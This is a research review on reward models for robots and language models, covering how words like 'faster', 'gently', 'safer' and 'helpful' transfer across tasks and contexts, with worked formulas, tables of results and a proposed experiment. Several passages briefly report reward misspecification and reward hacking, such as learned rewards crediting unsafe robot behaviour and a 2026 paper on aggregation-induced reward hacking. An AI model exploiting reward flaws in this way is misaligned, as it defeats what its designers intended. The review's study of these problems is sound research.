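*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) trained one reward function on demonstrations in simulated houses, using commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y". The reward network turns each command into one vector, multiplies it entry by entry with a vector for what the robot sees, and computes the reward from the result. A planner that found the best behaviour under this reward succeeded on 51.9% of new combinations of objects and places in familiar houses, and on 36.4% of tasks in new houses. A network that learned to copy the best actions directly succeeded on 19.6% and 8.5%, respectively.

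This gives rewards a real advantage over copied behaviour, because the route to the cup differs between houses while the cup looks much the same. However, only goal words transferred here. The reward function mostly has to recognise objects and places, and one of its common mistakes was to reward the robot for reaching the destination without putting the object down.

In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) designed a reward model to learn what a robot should accomplish but not how it should do so. The model learns to give a video a higher score for its own caption than for other captions, and to raise the score as a successful attempt proceeds. They trained it on 40 Meta-World tasks, then used it to help robots learn six others. Success averaged 72% for robots that received both the learned reward and a signal when they completed the task, compared with 41% for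 robots that received only the signal. With a reward model trained on videos of other robots, the gain over 25 tasks was much smaller, from 58% to 63%.

The model reduces each video to 12 frames spread over its whole length, so it would have trouble with "faster" even if the captions used the word. If one arm opens a drawer in five seconds and another follows the same path in ten, their frames are nearly identical.

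Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, come closer to describing manner. After each attempt, a model that accepts images and text looks at several frames and fills in a form with an error code, an explanation and a suggested fix. One code is "insufficient_force", for touching the right object without pushing or pulling properly. Another is for approaching from the wrong direction. The system turns this feedback into a vector in the same space as the camera images. If c is the cosine between the current image and the feedback, and c′ is the cosine one step later, the robot receives an extra reward of roughly

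tanh((γc′ − c) / k)

Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and k sets how sharply it responds. The reward is positive when a movement brings the image closer to the feedback. This resembles potential-based shaping, but tanh and some further weights change each term, so the terms no longer cancel exactly.

Feedback here is a point to move towards, not a direction of change. Training also pulls the feedback towards images from successful steps and pushes it away from images from failures. Moving towards the feedback may therefore mean little more than moving towards success, whatever error code the form contains.

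On ten Meta-World tasks with randomly placed goals, success averaged 70.4%, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method. On six versions of these tasks, success averaged 98.9% with the form's fixed list of codes and 78.9% with free text, although most of the gap came from one button task, where the scores were 93% and 10%. This supports using small vocabularies with written definitions, but it doesn't show that manner words transfer to new tasks, because the tests covered only new goal positions and camera angles. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't check whether "insufficient_force" has the same effect on a door as on a button.

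### Reward models in 2026

Reward models have become much larger and more general since then, but most still judge whether a robot is achieving its goal. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods and sorted them by what their outputs measure: success, progress through the task, which attempt is better, the time or reward still to come, or a mixture of these. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes recent general-purpose models as mainly scoring progress, preference or success. *RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 models that accept images and text, asking them to grade how much of the task a robot has completed by the end of an attempt.

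In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one of the broadest of these models on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. It estimates progress and success, and predicts which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. To teach it to use the instruction, they showed it pairs of videos, one of the requested task and one of a different task. In real-world applications, robots that learned with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that learned with the best alternative. The instructions carry over to new scenes and laboratories, but they do so as descriptions of tasks.

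Robometer is trained on eight frames from each video, whatever the video's length. This stops it from using length as a shortcut for quality, but it also removes most of the evidence about pace. The survey describes other models that learn to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. These models score a slow, correct attempt lower than a quick one in the same state, whether or not anyone asked for speed.

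The survey's benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots and tests 27 reward models. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but step-by-step scores tended to follow how much of the attempt had elapsed rather than what the robot had achieved. The survey also cites a real-robot experiment in which Tian and colleagues found that learned rewards gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour that human judges rejected. A designer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises "put the cup on the shelf" will also score "safely" correctly.

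Torne and colleagues built the nearest successor to the work of Yang and colleagues, a reward model that also lets annotators name qualities in their own words. They avoided a fixed list of qualities because it would limit how well the model generalises between phrases with similar meanings, such as "faster" and "more quickly". The manner word "speed" did transfer from the left peg to the right peg, but this is a very narrow range.

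### Descriptions of how to move

Hwang, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *MotIF*, tested a wider range of instructions about manner. Their model takes a task, a description of a motion, and a picture of the final scene with the path of the hand drawn on it, and predicts whether the motion fits the description. They trained it on 653 human and 100 robot demonstrations from a dataset covering 13 task categories, and tested it on other robot demonstrations, which included unfamiliar motions, tasks and surroundings. Its precision was at least double that of the general-purpose models available at the time, and its recall was at least 56% higher in relative terms.

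This shows that some descriptions of how to move can carry over to new tasks. But these descriptions, such as "move up and down", "make a detour" and "move farther from the laptop", refer to shapes and distances visible in the picture, where a quick and a slow motion along the same path look the same. The test was also fairly easy, since the wrong descriptions for each motion were the ten least similar to the right one.

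One of their examples suggests why "careful" would be harder. A careful person shaking a drink might move it from side to side to avoid a spill, while someone carrying a full cup past a laptop should take a detour. The dataset labels both movements, so a person has worked out what care requires in each task before the model receives the description.

Robots that act on instructions directly also struggle with instructions about how to do a task, such as where to grasp a carrot. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, distinguish these from instructions about what to do. They studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For each failed attempt, they had another model write a correction based on the video. They then reran the attempt with the correction, and again with its opposite, which reversed details such as the direction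 of movement. Across three general models, 12.8% of the failed attempts succeeded with the correction and 11.8% with its opposite.

After retraining on descriptions of each part of a movement, the arms followed the direction in a correction about 84% of the time, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. The improvement did not extend to demanding or unfamiliar instructions, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier. A reward model might do better than these robot controllers because it only has to recognise a manner, not produce it. Opposite instructions are still a useful check for reward models, because if rewards for "gently" and "roughly" give the same ranking, the word has had no effect.

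### An experiment on manner words

An easy first experiment could reuse the two simulators from Yang and colleagues. Researchers would train one trajectory network on both, leaving out the button task's pairs about speed but keeping its pairs about height, so the network could still learn what that arm and scene look like. They would then check whether the direction for "move faster" ranks button-pushing motions correctly by speed. This would test whether a direction still works with a different arm and scene when the word refers to the same quantity.

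A fuller experiment needs a word that might refer to different quantities, such as "gently". Researchers could use one robot arm to set down a glass, close a drawer, wipe a plate and pour water. They would record many successful attempts at each task, so that recognising the goal doesn't help tell the attempts apart. Speed, contact force and smoothness should vary independently, because otherwise a direction for "slowly" could be mistaken for one for "gently". The recordings should include force readings and real timing, which a dozen still frames would not capture.

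The same people would compare pairs of attempts in all four tasks. For each pair, they would say separately which attempt was gentler, which they preferred, and whether each was gentle enough. The system would learn a direction for "more gently" from three tasks and use it to order pairs in the fourth. The researchers would repeat this with each task left out in turn. For comparison, the system would also learn a direction from other pairs in the left-out task.

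Some pairs should appear twice, to measure how consistent people are. If people give the same answer both times for 82% of these pairs and their mistakes are independent, each answer is right about 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfect direction would match 90% of the answers, and one that orders 80% of pairs correctly would match 74%. With 400 pairs in the new task, the margin of error would be about four points, small enough to tell the two directions apart.

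| Result in the new task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The transferred direction does as well as the task's own | "Gently" refers to the same quantity, or to quantities that vary together |
| The task's own direction does well; the transferred one follows speed while people follow force | Change of dimension, if the old tasks' own answers also followed speed |
| Both directions do badly, though people are consistent | The network or its data is at fault, not necessarily the word |
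| The transferred direction does well, but people want the less gentle attempt even when nothing else differs | Change of desirability |
| It does well, and people still want gentleness but give up less speed for it | Change of importance |
| It does well, but people require a different amount before they call an attempt gentle enough | Change of standard |
| "More gently" and "more roughly" give the same order | The system ignores the manner word |

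The researchers should then train the arm on the transferred direction and measure the force it uses, in case training produces a strange motion that nobody recorded, such as hovering over the table for a minute before letting go of the glass.

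## Robot experiments that model context

Someone who wants a robot arm to stay clear of a hot stove may not mind it passing over a cold one. A fixed direction that rewards distance from the stove would send the arm on a needless detour whenever the stove is off. Relearning the whole reward would also be unnecessary, because the person cares about safety as much as before. Several research groups have looked for methods that keep the concept the same and let the situation determine what it requires.

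### One preference with different demands

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes how important a feature is (its "saliency") without changing the underlying preference. A stove's heat affects how much distance from it contributes to safety, but not how a person trades safety against efficiency. They add that this effect doesn't depend on the preference, so a cold stove should make distance largely irrelevant whether a person puts safety or efficiency first.

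Their method starts from features that somebody has already named, such as distance from the stove. It then adjusts each one to the situation with a calibrated feature:

φ′(φ(s), s)

Here s is the state, φ(s) is the original feature, and φ′ is a small neural network that takes both and returns a number between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the network which parts of the state count as context. For stove distance, it has to learn to use the stove's heat and to ignore the position of the laptop. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

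r(s) = θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …

The weights θ represent the preference and stay the same in every context. A system could store "safer" as a set of these weights, but the features they apply to would still change with the situation.

### The stove, worked through

To simulate people's answers, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues wrote down how an imagined person judges distance from a stove. With distance φ and heat c both scaled from 0 to 1, the calibrated feature is 1 whenever c = 0. For any c above 0 it is

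φ′ = (φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3

with negative results raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. The table applies this formula.

| Distance from stove | Off (c = 0) | Barely warm (c = 0.1) | Medium (c = 0.5) | Full heat (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a robot can carry a cup straight over a stove (distance 0) or around it (distance 1), and the detour passes close to a laptop. Let the laptop feature be 0.9 for the direct route and 0.3 for the detour, and let the weights be 1 for the stove and 0.5 for the laptop. With the stove off, the stove feature is 1 for both routes, so the direct route scores 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, the detour scores 1 + 0.15 = 1.15, and the robot goes straight over. At medium heat the direct route scores 0.45, and the robot takes the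 detour, although the weights are the same. With the original distance feature, the robot would take the detour even when the stove was cold.

Heat has two effects in the table, both of which Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call saliency. Turning the stove on makes distance start to matter, which is a change in its importance. Turning the heat up also raises the distance that counts as far enough from the stove, from 0.54 when it is barely warm to 0.87 at medium heat and 1 at full heat. This second effect is a change in the standard, and simply giving distance more weight as heat increases could not produce it.

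Oddly, this imagined person gives every distance below 0.73 a score of zero when the burner is at full heat, so a robot that can't get further than 0.7 away gains nothing by keeping its distance.

### Asking about one feature at a time

An ordinary preference question can't separate the weights from the effects of context. Someone who prefers the route over a warm stove may think distance from the stove doesn't matter at that heat, or may care about it but care more about the laptop. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore begin with contextual queries, which show two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a single named feature, given the context.

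For laptop distance, one state might have an empty mug near the laptop and the other a full mug near it, and most people would pick the state with the empty mug. For stove distance with the stove off in both states, they would call the two states equal, wherever the arm is. The method fits φ′ to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model, using the difference between the two states' φ′ values. The loss for a tie is lowest when these values are equal. The researchers weight ties ten times as heavily as other answers because ties show which parts of the state make no difference.

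After this stage the calibrated features stay fixed. The robot then asks ordinary questions about which state the person prefers and uses the answers to fit θ.

### Results with simulated people

The experiments used a simulated arm at a table in three environments.

| Environment | Features | What varies with context |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted block | Distance from stove, distance from laptop, height above table | Stove heat, weight of the block |
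| Cup | Distance from stove, distance from laptop, angle of the cup | Stove heat, fullness of the cup |
| Utensil | Distance from stove, distance from a person, whether the utensil points at the person | Stove heat, sharpness of the utensil |

The main baselines were multi-task methods, which learn one representation of the state from preferences under 10, 25 or 50 different rewards. This representation is meant to capture the effects of context in the process. Another baseline learned from a single reward. Every method first received 100 queries if context affected one feature, or 300 if it affected all three. The researchers then trained ten new rewards on top of each representation and measured how often each learned reward ordered two states correctly.

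| Environment and affected features | Calibrated, 5 queries | Best baseline, 5 queries | Calibrated, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, stove distance only | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block, all three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup, stove distance only | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup, all three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil, stove distance only | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
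| Utensil, all three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

The largest gain, about 15 percentage points, came in the block task where context affected only stove distance. When context affected all three features, the gains were between 4 and 10 points. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. This comparison counts only queries in the second stage, after each method had already used its first 100 or 300.

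Some of the advantage comes from the design of the comparison. In the single-feature tests, all 100 early queries went to the affected feature, on the assumption that a user could point it out, while a baseline with 50 training rewards had two queries for each. The simulated people also had rewards of exactly the form that the method fits, with fixed weights on calibrated features. The results are good evidence that the method saves data if context works as Forsey-Smerek and colleagues say, but they can't show that context works that way for real people.

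The simulations also hardly test the case that motivated the method. Heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so almost no state had the stove completely off. Under the formula, passing directly over the stove is unacceptable even at a thousandth of full heat, so examples with heat near zero don't show what happens at zero. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that their networks failed to learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty, and they attribute this to random sampling, which missed important regions. The test states came from the same random draw, so the accuracy figures in the table barely reflect this failure.

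### What twelve people taught the robot

Twelve people then taught two calibrated features in the utensil environment: distance from a person, adjusted for the utensil's sharpness, and distance from the stove, adjusted for its heat. Each participant answered 100 contextual queries per feature. They inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature, trained on none, 25, 50 or all 100 of their answers, and rated how well each matched what they wanted.

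On a scale from 4 to 28, participants gave the original feature an average rating of 12.3. The versions with 25, 50 and 100 answers averaged 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, so 50 answers were about as good as 100. Heat and sharpness took only a few fixed values here, including "off" for the stove, and the failure from the simulations didn't recur. However, participants judged pictures of the learned features, not a robot acting on a reward made from them.

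Before answering, the participants also wrote down what they wanted. Six of the twelve gave the same general rule, that sharper utensils should stay further from the person, and seven wanted more distance from the stove at higher heat. The others varied in ways that matter for a shared vocabulary. One wanted the arm at least half a countertop away whenever the stove was on, another wanted it outside a fixed circle whatever the context, and another made an exception for spatulas.

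The figure of "about half" is rough because one reviewer sorted the answers and grouped vague statements together. People who agreed that hotter means further may have had different distances in mind. The instructions had also told participants that they would teach the robot how heat should affect distance, which probably made their answers more alike. Still, at least one participant wanted the arm to avoid the space above the stove even when the stove was off, so a feature calibrated on one person's answers could be wrong for another person.

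### What the method can represent and what it assumes

Calibrated features can handle changes in importance and standard, as the stove example shows. They can also handle more changes in desirability than the argument for them suggests. Between tasks, θ can change sign, and some of the simulated rewards did favour being near the stove. Within a task, φ′ can rise with a feature in one context and fall with it in another. For example, a network whose inputs were a door's opening force and the kind of door could give high scores to both stiff medicine cupboards and easy-to-open fire exits. Context would then determine which direction counts as good, as well as how much the feature matters.

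A word like "safer" is harder to share across tasks when the quantity it depends on changes. If the robot holds a sharp knife near a cold stove, stove distance adds the same amount to the reward everywhere, so only the knife's angle and distance from the person affect the ranking. If it holds a spoon near a hot stove, stove distance matters most. One fixed set of weights labelled "safer" would therefore track different quantities in the two cases. This works because someone listed stove distance and knife angle as features beforehand and left the network to learn when each one counts. If the danger is a child who might grab a cup, and no feature measures the child's distance, contextual queries can't cover it.

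Each state in these experiments consists of 23 numbers for positions, the orientation of the hand and two facts about the context. The states don't include speeds or forces, so the method as tested couldn't learn "faster" or "gently". A designer could add speeds and forces, but adding the speaker's purpose would be much harder.

Whether context changes importance or preference is also partly a matter of convention. Someone who values safety twice as much near a hot stove makes the same choices as someone whose values stay constant but for whom distance counts twice as much there. Contextual queries could help test the difference, because they determine φ′ without using θ. Researchers could fit θ separately to people's choices around cold, warm and hot stoves, and check whether it stays the same. The simulations assumed the answer, and the twelve participants made no choices of this kind.

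### Working out a preference from a request

A robot could also keep its features fixed and use the situation to interpret what somebody says. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied this with flight bookings in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. A person who says "the JetBlue flight" is choosing a flight but also revealing that the airline matters, since "the expensive flight" might have described the same one.

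Lin and colleagues model the speaker as doing a mixture of two things. If u is the remark, θ the person's weights and M the set of flights on offer, the probability of the remark is

P(u | θ, M) = α × P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The first part covers remarks that get the right flight booked now, and the second covers those that describe the person's tastes. Bayes' rule then lets the formula be used to infer the weights from a remark, so that weights under which the remark was likely become more probable. Linguists call this kind of reasoning about why a speaker chose certain words pragmatic.

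Suppose the only JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. A customer who likes JetBlue and one who likes expensive flights would both choose it, so the choice alone doesn't show which preference a customer has. Suppose also that both call it "the JetBlue flight" half the time when they are only pointing it out. When describing their tastes, the first uses those words 90% of the time and the second 10%. With α = 0.5, which weights the two uses equally, the remark has a probability of 0.7 from the first customer and 0.3 from the second. If both kinds of customer were equally likely beforehand, the remark raises the chance that the customer likes JetBlue from 50% to 70%. Treating it as only a description of taste would raise that chance to 90%, which is too confident if people often use an airline's name just to point out a flight.

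The data came from a game between pairs of online workers. One player received random weights on eight features of a flight, such as price and carrier, and the other had to book the best of three flights, with new flights in every round. The players produced 2,568 remarks in 813 games. Lin and colleagues tested their model on the 91 games with the highest scores. They measured how often the inferred weights led to the best flight in new random sets of three.

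| Method | Best flight chosen in new sets |
|---|---|
| Uses only the flight the remark refers to | 52.8% |
| Uses only the remark as a description | 57.8% |
| Uses both | 59.1% |
| Told three of the eight weights, knows nothing of the rest | 60.2% |

Random guessing would score 33%. Most of the improvement over the first method comes from treating words as descriptions, and adding the choice of flight contributes only another 1.3 points. Combining the two helps more as the conversation goes on, because people tend to keep mentioning the same striking features, while their choices reveal something about every feature. The system could do better still if it could tell which remarks were descriptions and which merely pointed to a flight. An ideal switch between the two simpler methods scored 62.9%.

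The situation helps explain why the speaker chose certain words, but it doesn't change what those words describe. P_reward doesn't depend on the flights on offer, so "cheap", as a description, gives the same evidence about the weight on price whether tickets cost 60 dollars or 600. Lin and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It is reasonable for prices in a single game, where every flight has the same eight features, but the experiment couldn't show whether a word refers to different features in different tasks.

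### Completing a vague instruction

The instruction "stay away" omits what to stay away from. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a demonstration to infer the missing object. They give a language model the instruction, the path along which a person guided a robot arm, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends around a laptop, the model should produce "stay away from the laptop". When several readings fit, it returns all of them.

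A language model then marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant to the completed instruction. For the laptop, the positions of the hand and the laptop are relevant, and the position of the person isn't. This list of marks is the mask. The reward is a neural network that takes the state and the instruction, and its training penalises any change in reward when an irrelevant number changes:

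mask penalty = sum over irrelevant parts j of |r(state with part j altered) − r(state)|

The penalty guards against learning from coincidences. In a few demonstrations that avoid the laptop, the arm may happen to stay near the person, and a network trained without the mask could learn to reward staying near the person.

Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be easier, but it fails badly when the language model marks a number wrongly, because the network can't recover information it never receives, whereas demonstrations can outweigh a penalty. In the experiments, deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks the language model generated, while the penalty worked with both.

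The robot had to hand over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Simulated users could want more of a feature, want less of it or have no preference, which gave 242 possible combinations across five features. The method performed up to 15% better than an earlier approach that conditions the reward on language without masks, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the paths its rewards rated best fell short of the true best by 44.8% less than the earlier approach's paths did.

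The test of vague instructions was much smaller. It covered six preferences, staying close to or far from the table, the laptop or the person, with only one active at a time. Some instructions left out the object ("stay close"), and others gave only the object ("table"). The completed instructions included the right one 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Marked parts that were relevant | Relevant parts that were marked | Combined score (F1) |
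|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% | 0.670 |
| Completed from the demonstration | 71% | 88% | 0.783 |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% | 0.882 |

This handles a change of dimension in a limited way. "Stay away" refers to distance from the laptop in one demonstration and distance from the table in another, and the system infers which. "Table" doesn't specify whether being near the table is desirable, so the system infers that from the demonstration too. But context supplies missing words here, and the full sentence "stay away from the laptop" keeps its meaning in every scene. Preference models for text can also identify the context before judging the text, as in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues.

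Nobody tested whether the method could fill in the meaning of "carefully". A language model might well expand it to "keep the full mug upright" after seeing a suitable demonstration. An instruction to pay attention would be harder to infer, because paying attention may not change the demonstrated path.

### A new reward for every remark

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in letting context determine what words mean. A person watches a simulated robot and comments freely on it. One language model interprets the comment using images of the attempt and the person's earlier comments, then plans the task in stages. A second model writes code for a new reward function. The robot trains on several versions of it, and the person picks the result they like best before commenting again.

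Most of the interpretation happens in the first step. In one case, the robot had been pushing a ball towards a target, and the person had asked whether the ball could start further back. The person then said, "no, get it to the center". The system has to identify "it" as the ball and "center" as the middle of the target. It also has to treat "no" as a complaint about the attempt, not the goal, and retain the earlier request to start further back.

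People made 116 such remarks, in 35 sequences of two to four, across five simulated environments. After 86% of the remarks, they were more satisfied than before, and the robots succeeded at the task as the code defined it 87% of the time. ROSETTA did about as well as two earlier systems that write reward code, Eureka and Text2Reward, when a remark corrected a fault in the same task, and better than them when a remark expressed a change in what the person wanted.

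Srivastava and colleagues report a success rate of 73% and a satisfaction score of 76, where 50 means no change, for remarks that depend on context, which here means earlier parts of the conversation. For instance, a person might say "red on top" and then "other one actually", which nobody could interpret alone. In a comparison of different versions of the system, the satisfaction score for these remarks fell from 80 to 68 when the first step was removed. This is good evidence that the system can work out what a remark refers to, but it doesn't show that the system can tell when "safe" or "gentle" calls for a different measurement.

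One example does use a word from a typical reward vocabulary. When a person said "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the system computed a speed from three numbers in the state and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever that speed exceeded 0.02. This code specifies everything that could change between tasks. The three numbers determine the dimension, 0.02 is the standard, 0.5 is the importance, and the minus sign makes speed undesirable. Anyone who knows the simulator can check whose speed is being measured and object if it's the wrong one.

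The language model generated the values 0.02 and 0.5, which were not in the remark, and it would generate values again for the next task. The system has no stored definition of "slow" that a designer could test once and reuse.

### Flexibility against inspection

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes rewards written as code as relatively easy to interpret and modify, but warns that they can be precise and still misaligned with what people want if the variables available to the program leave out something important. For example, if a person is worried about noise and the program has no variable for it, a precise penalty on hand speed doesn't address that concern.

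A robot's success rate doesn't show whether its reward function matches what the person wants. Srivastava and colleagues found that their system sometimes returned the old reward almost unchanged after an oddly worded remark, and the robot then scored well at a task the person no longer wanted. In another case, a person asked the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of picking it up. The person preferred an attempt with a feeble push, which never met the code's definition of success, to attempts that met it by picking the ball up. The push mattered more to the person than the ball's final position, but the code gave more weight to the final position.

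Using the same vector for a phrase in every task avoids some of this uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues do this in their method for learning from stated reasons, so two tasks can't receive different versions of a phrase by accident. A designer with five phrases and forty tasks has to examine five vectors instead of as many as two hundred pieces of generated code. But someone still has to check in the tasks themselves whether people mean the same thing by each phrase, because examining the vectors can't show this.

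Generated code could make that check easier. Researchers could give a system like ROSETTA the remark "be more careful" in forty tasks and list the variables, signs and thresholds in the resulting code. If thirty of the programs penalise contact force, force is a sensible candidate for a shared component, and it would probably fail in the other ten tasks. People would have to confirm the list, since it reflects how a language model interprets "careful", but researchers could use it to choose which tasks to ask about first.

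The other methods produce more that a person can examine. Lin and colleagues' method produces eight weights for each customer, which anyone can read and reuse for the next booking. Masked IRL produces a completed instruction and a mask that a user could correct, although its reward is a network that nobody can read. The participants who taught calibrated features could move a slider for the stove's heat and watch the scores around the stove change, which is probably the most direct way for an ordinary user to find a mistake.

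Once a robot has learned a calibrated feature such as stove distance in one environment, it can also use that feature in any new reward there without retraining. But Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained the stove feature separately in each of their three environments, even though the simulated person felt the same about the stove in all of them. A simple next test would be to move the feature from the cup environment to the utensil environment. Without that transfer, each user would have to teach the feature again in every new setting, and the study's instructions allowed 8 to 10 minutes for each round of 100 queries.

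## Preference data and written criteria for language models

A robot that relearns stove distance in each new kitchen works in only one kitchen at a time. A chatbot gets requests for recipes, tax help and medical advice within the same minute, and its developer often scores all the answers with one reward function. Words such as "helpful", "safe" and "concise" therefore have to apply to far more kinds of task than "faster" does for a robot arm. There is also much more evidence about text, because several public datasets record which of two responses people preferred. These data can show whether people want more of a quality in every setting. Theories of word meaning don't predict this, and most robot experiments did not test it.

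### Named scores and changing weights

An ordinary reward model for text takes a prompt and a response and gives a single score. Nobody can tell from a high score whether the response was helpful or merely long. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 named attributes separately, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

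A language model turns the prompt x and the response y into an embedding φ(x, y). Each attribute k has a fixed direction wₖ, fitted to existing ratings, and its score is rₖ = wₖ · φ(x, y). A small second network looks only at the prompt and produces a weight gₖ(x) for each attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

R = g₁(x)r′₁ + g₂(x)r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉

where r′ₖ is the attribute's score after a correction for length. Wang and colleagues let the weights depend on the prompt because safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily produce a dangerous answer, and much less in a maths problem.

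ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The ordinary reward model whose language model it reused scored 83.6. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). It may not come from the changing weights, because ArmoRM also learned from numerical ratings, while the ordinary model learned only from choices.

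Each attribute keeps its direction, but the direction of the total reward is the weighted sum of the 19 attribute directions and changes with the prompt. In this respect, "good response" works like Geach's "good". *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, offers the average of the 19 directions as an approximation but warns that treating ArmoRM as having any single direction would be misleading.

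### What a changing weight can absorb

A weight that depends on the prompt is designed to handle changes in how much an attribute matters. It is less suited to changes in whether the attribute is desirable, because a weight that can't go below zero can stop an attribute from counting but can't make it count against a response.

Verbosity shows the difficulty. Most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues corrected each one:

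r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ × r_verbosity

They chose λₖ so that the corrected score no longer rose or fell with verbosity in a reference dataset, and used the same λₖ for every prompt. Suppose only helpfulness and safety have any weight, with λ at 0.5 and 0.1 (invented numbers). For a maths question with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward includes −(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) = −0.42 times the verbosity score. For a risky question with the weights swapped, the multiplier is −0.18. The size of the penalty changes with the prompt, but it never becomes a bonus while the λs are positive. Even when someone asks for a long, leisurely bedtime story, extra length increases the reward only if it raises the other scores by more than the penalty.

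A designer could work around this by scoring "concise" and "thorough" as separate attributes. Moving weight from one to the other would then reverse the preference for length without any negative numbers, but the vocabulary would be longer.

Something other than the weights has to handle changes of standard and dimension. Two hundred words is concise for a contract summary but far too long for a text message, and changing the weight on "concise" won't move that threshold. ArmoRM's embedding might, because the network reads both the prompt and the response and can represent the same 200 words differently for each request. It will learn to do so only if the ratings cover both kinds of request. For dimension, the published model has two scores called helpfulness, from two datasets, and two called complexity, one of which is for code. Its vocabulary therefore partly separates the senses of a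 word, and the weights can choose among them.

Later systems differ in where the weights come from. *UniARM* (2026) describes a reward model that guides another model while it writes, using weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour that are supplied from outside. The researchers tested it with 36 settings of the three weights. In each, the weights were zero or positive and added up to 1. With these settings, a user can have the system ignore humour but can't ask it for fewer jokes.

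In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence change as training proceeds. Two earlier schemes of this kind gave a small Qwen model average scores of 78.94 and 78.74, while fixed equal weights gave 78.92 and the untrained model scored 57.91. All three qualities rose by about 18 to 23 points whichever of these weightings the researchers used. When attributes rise together like this, their weights hardly matter, and a designer learns nothing about whether the weights would be right in a task where the attributes pull apart. (ArmoRM supplied the scores, so they also share whatever ArmoRM gets wrong.)

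### Telling the model what the request is for

A prompt often contains too little information to determine the weights. A doctor and a worried parent may type the same question about a drug dose and want different answers. Pitis and colleagues point out that two annotators agree on only about 65% of preference questions in some datasets, and attribute much of the disagreement to facts about the user that the prompt leaves out.

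They split the problem into finding the context and judging the responses given that context. Let Δ be how much better response A really is than response B in the true context c. Let Δ̂(c) be the model's estimate when it knows c, and Δ̂(ĉ) its estimate when it assumes context ĉ. Then

|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Suppose a doctor would prefer the technical answer by 2 points. The model's estimate is 1.5 if the user is correctly identified as a doctor and −1 if the user is mistaken for a parent. In the second case the error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from underestimating the doctor's preference and 2.5 from misidentifying the user. More preference labels would reduce the 0.5, but reducing the 2.5 requires finding out who the user is.

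To test the judging step alone, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs. The examples in each pair share a prompt and two responses, but have different contexts, so that the better response in one is the worse response in the other. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student with a nutrition project should get the essay about vitamins, and a student entering a business competition should get the one about sales. A model that ignores the context scores 50% by design. In one version of the data, the context is a stated criterion, such as using verified nutritional facts, and in the other it describes the user's situation.

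| Judge | No context | Criterion stated | Situation described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such data | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 samples | – | 97% | 95% |

The untrained models did well when told which quality to look for. Their scores fell by 11 to 15 points when they had to work out the quality from the situation, while people's fell by two. A shared vocabulary would leave a model with this harder task, since "helpful" means only that the response should suit the situation. Training closed most of the gap, though the test examples were made in the same way as the training examples. The trained model scored 78.7%, up from 67.9%, on a separate collection of system prompts it hadn't seen.

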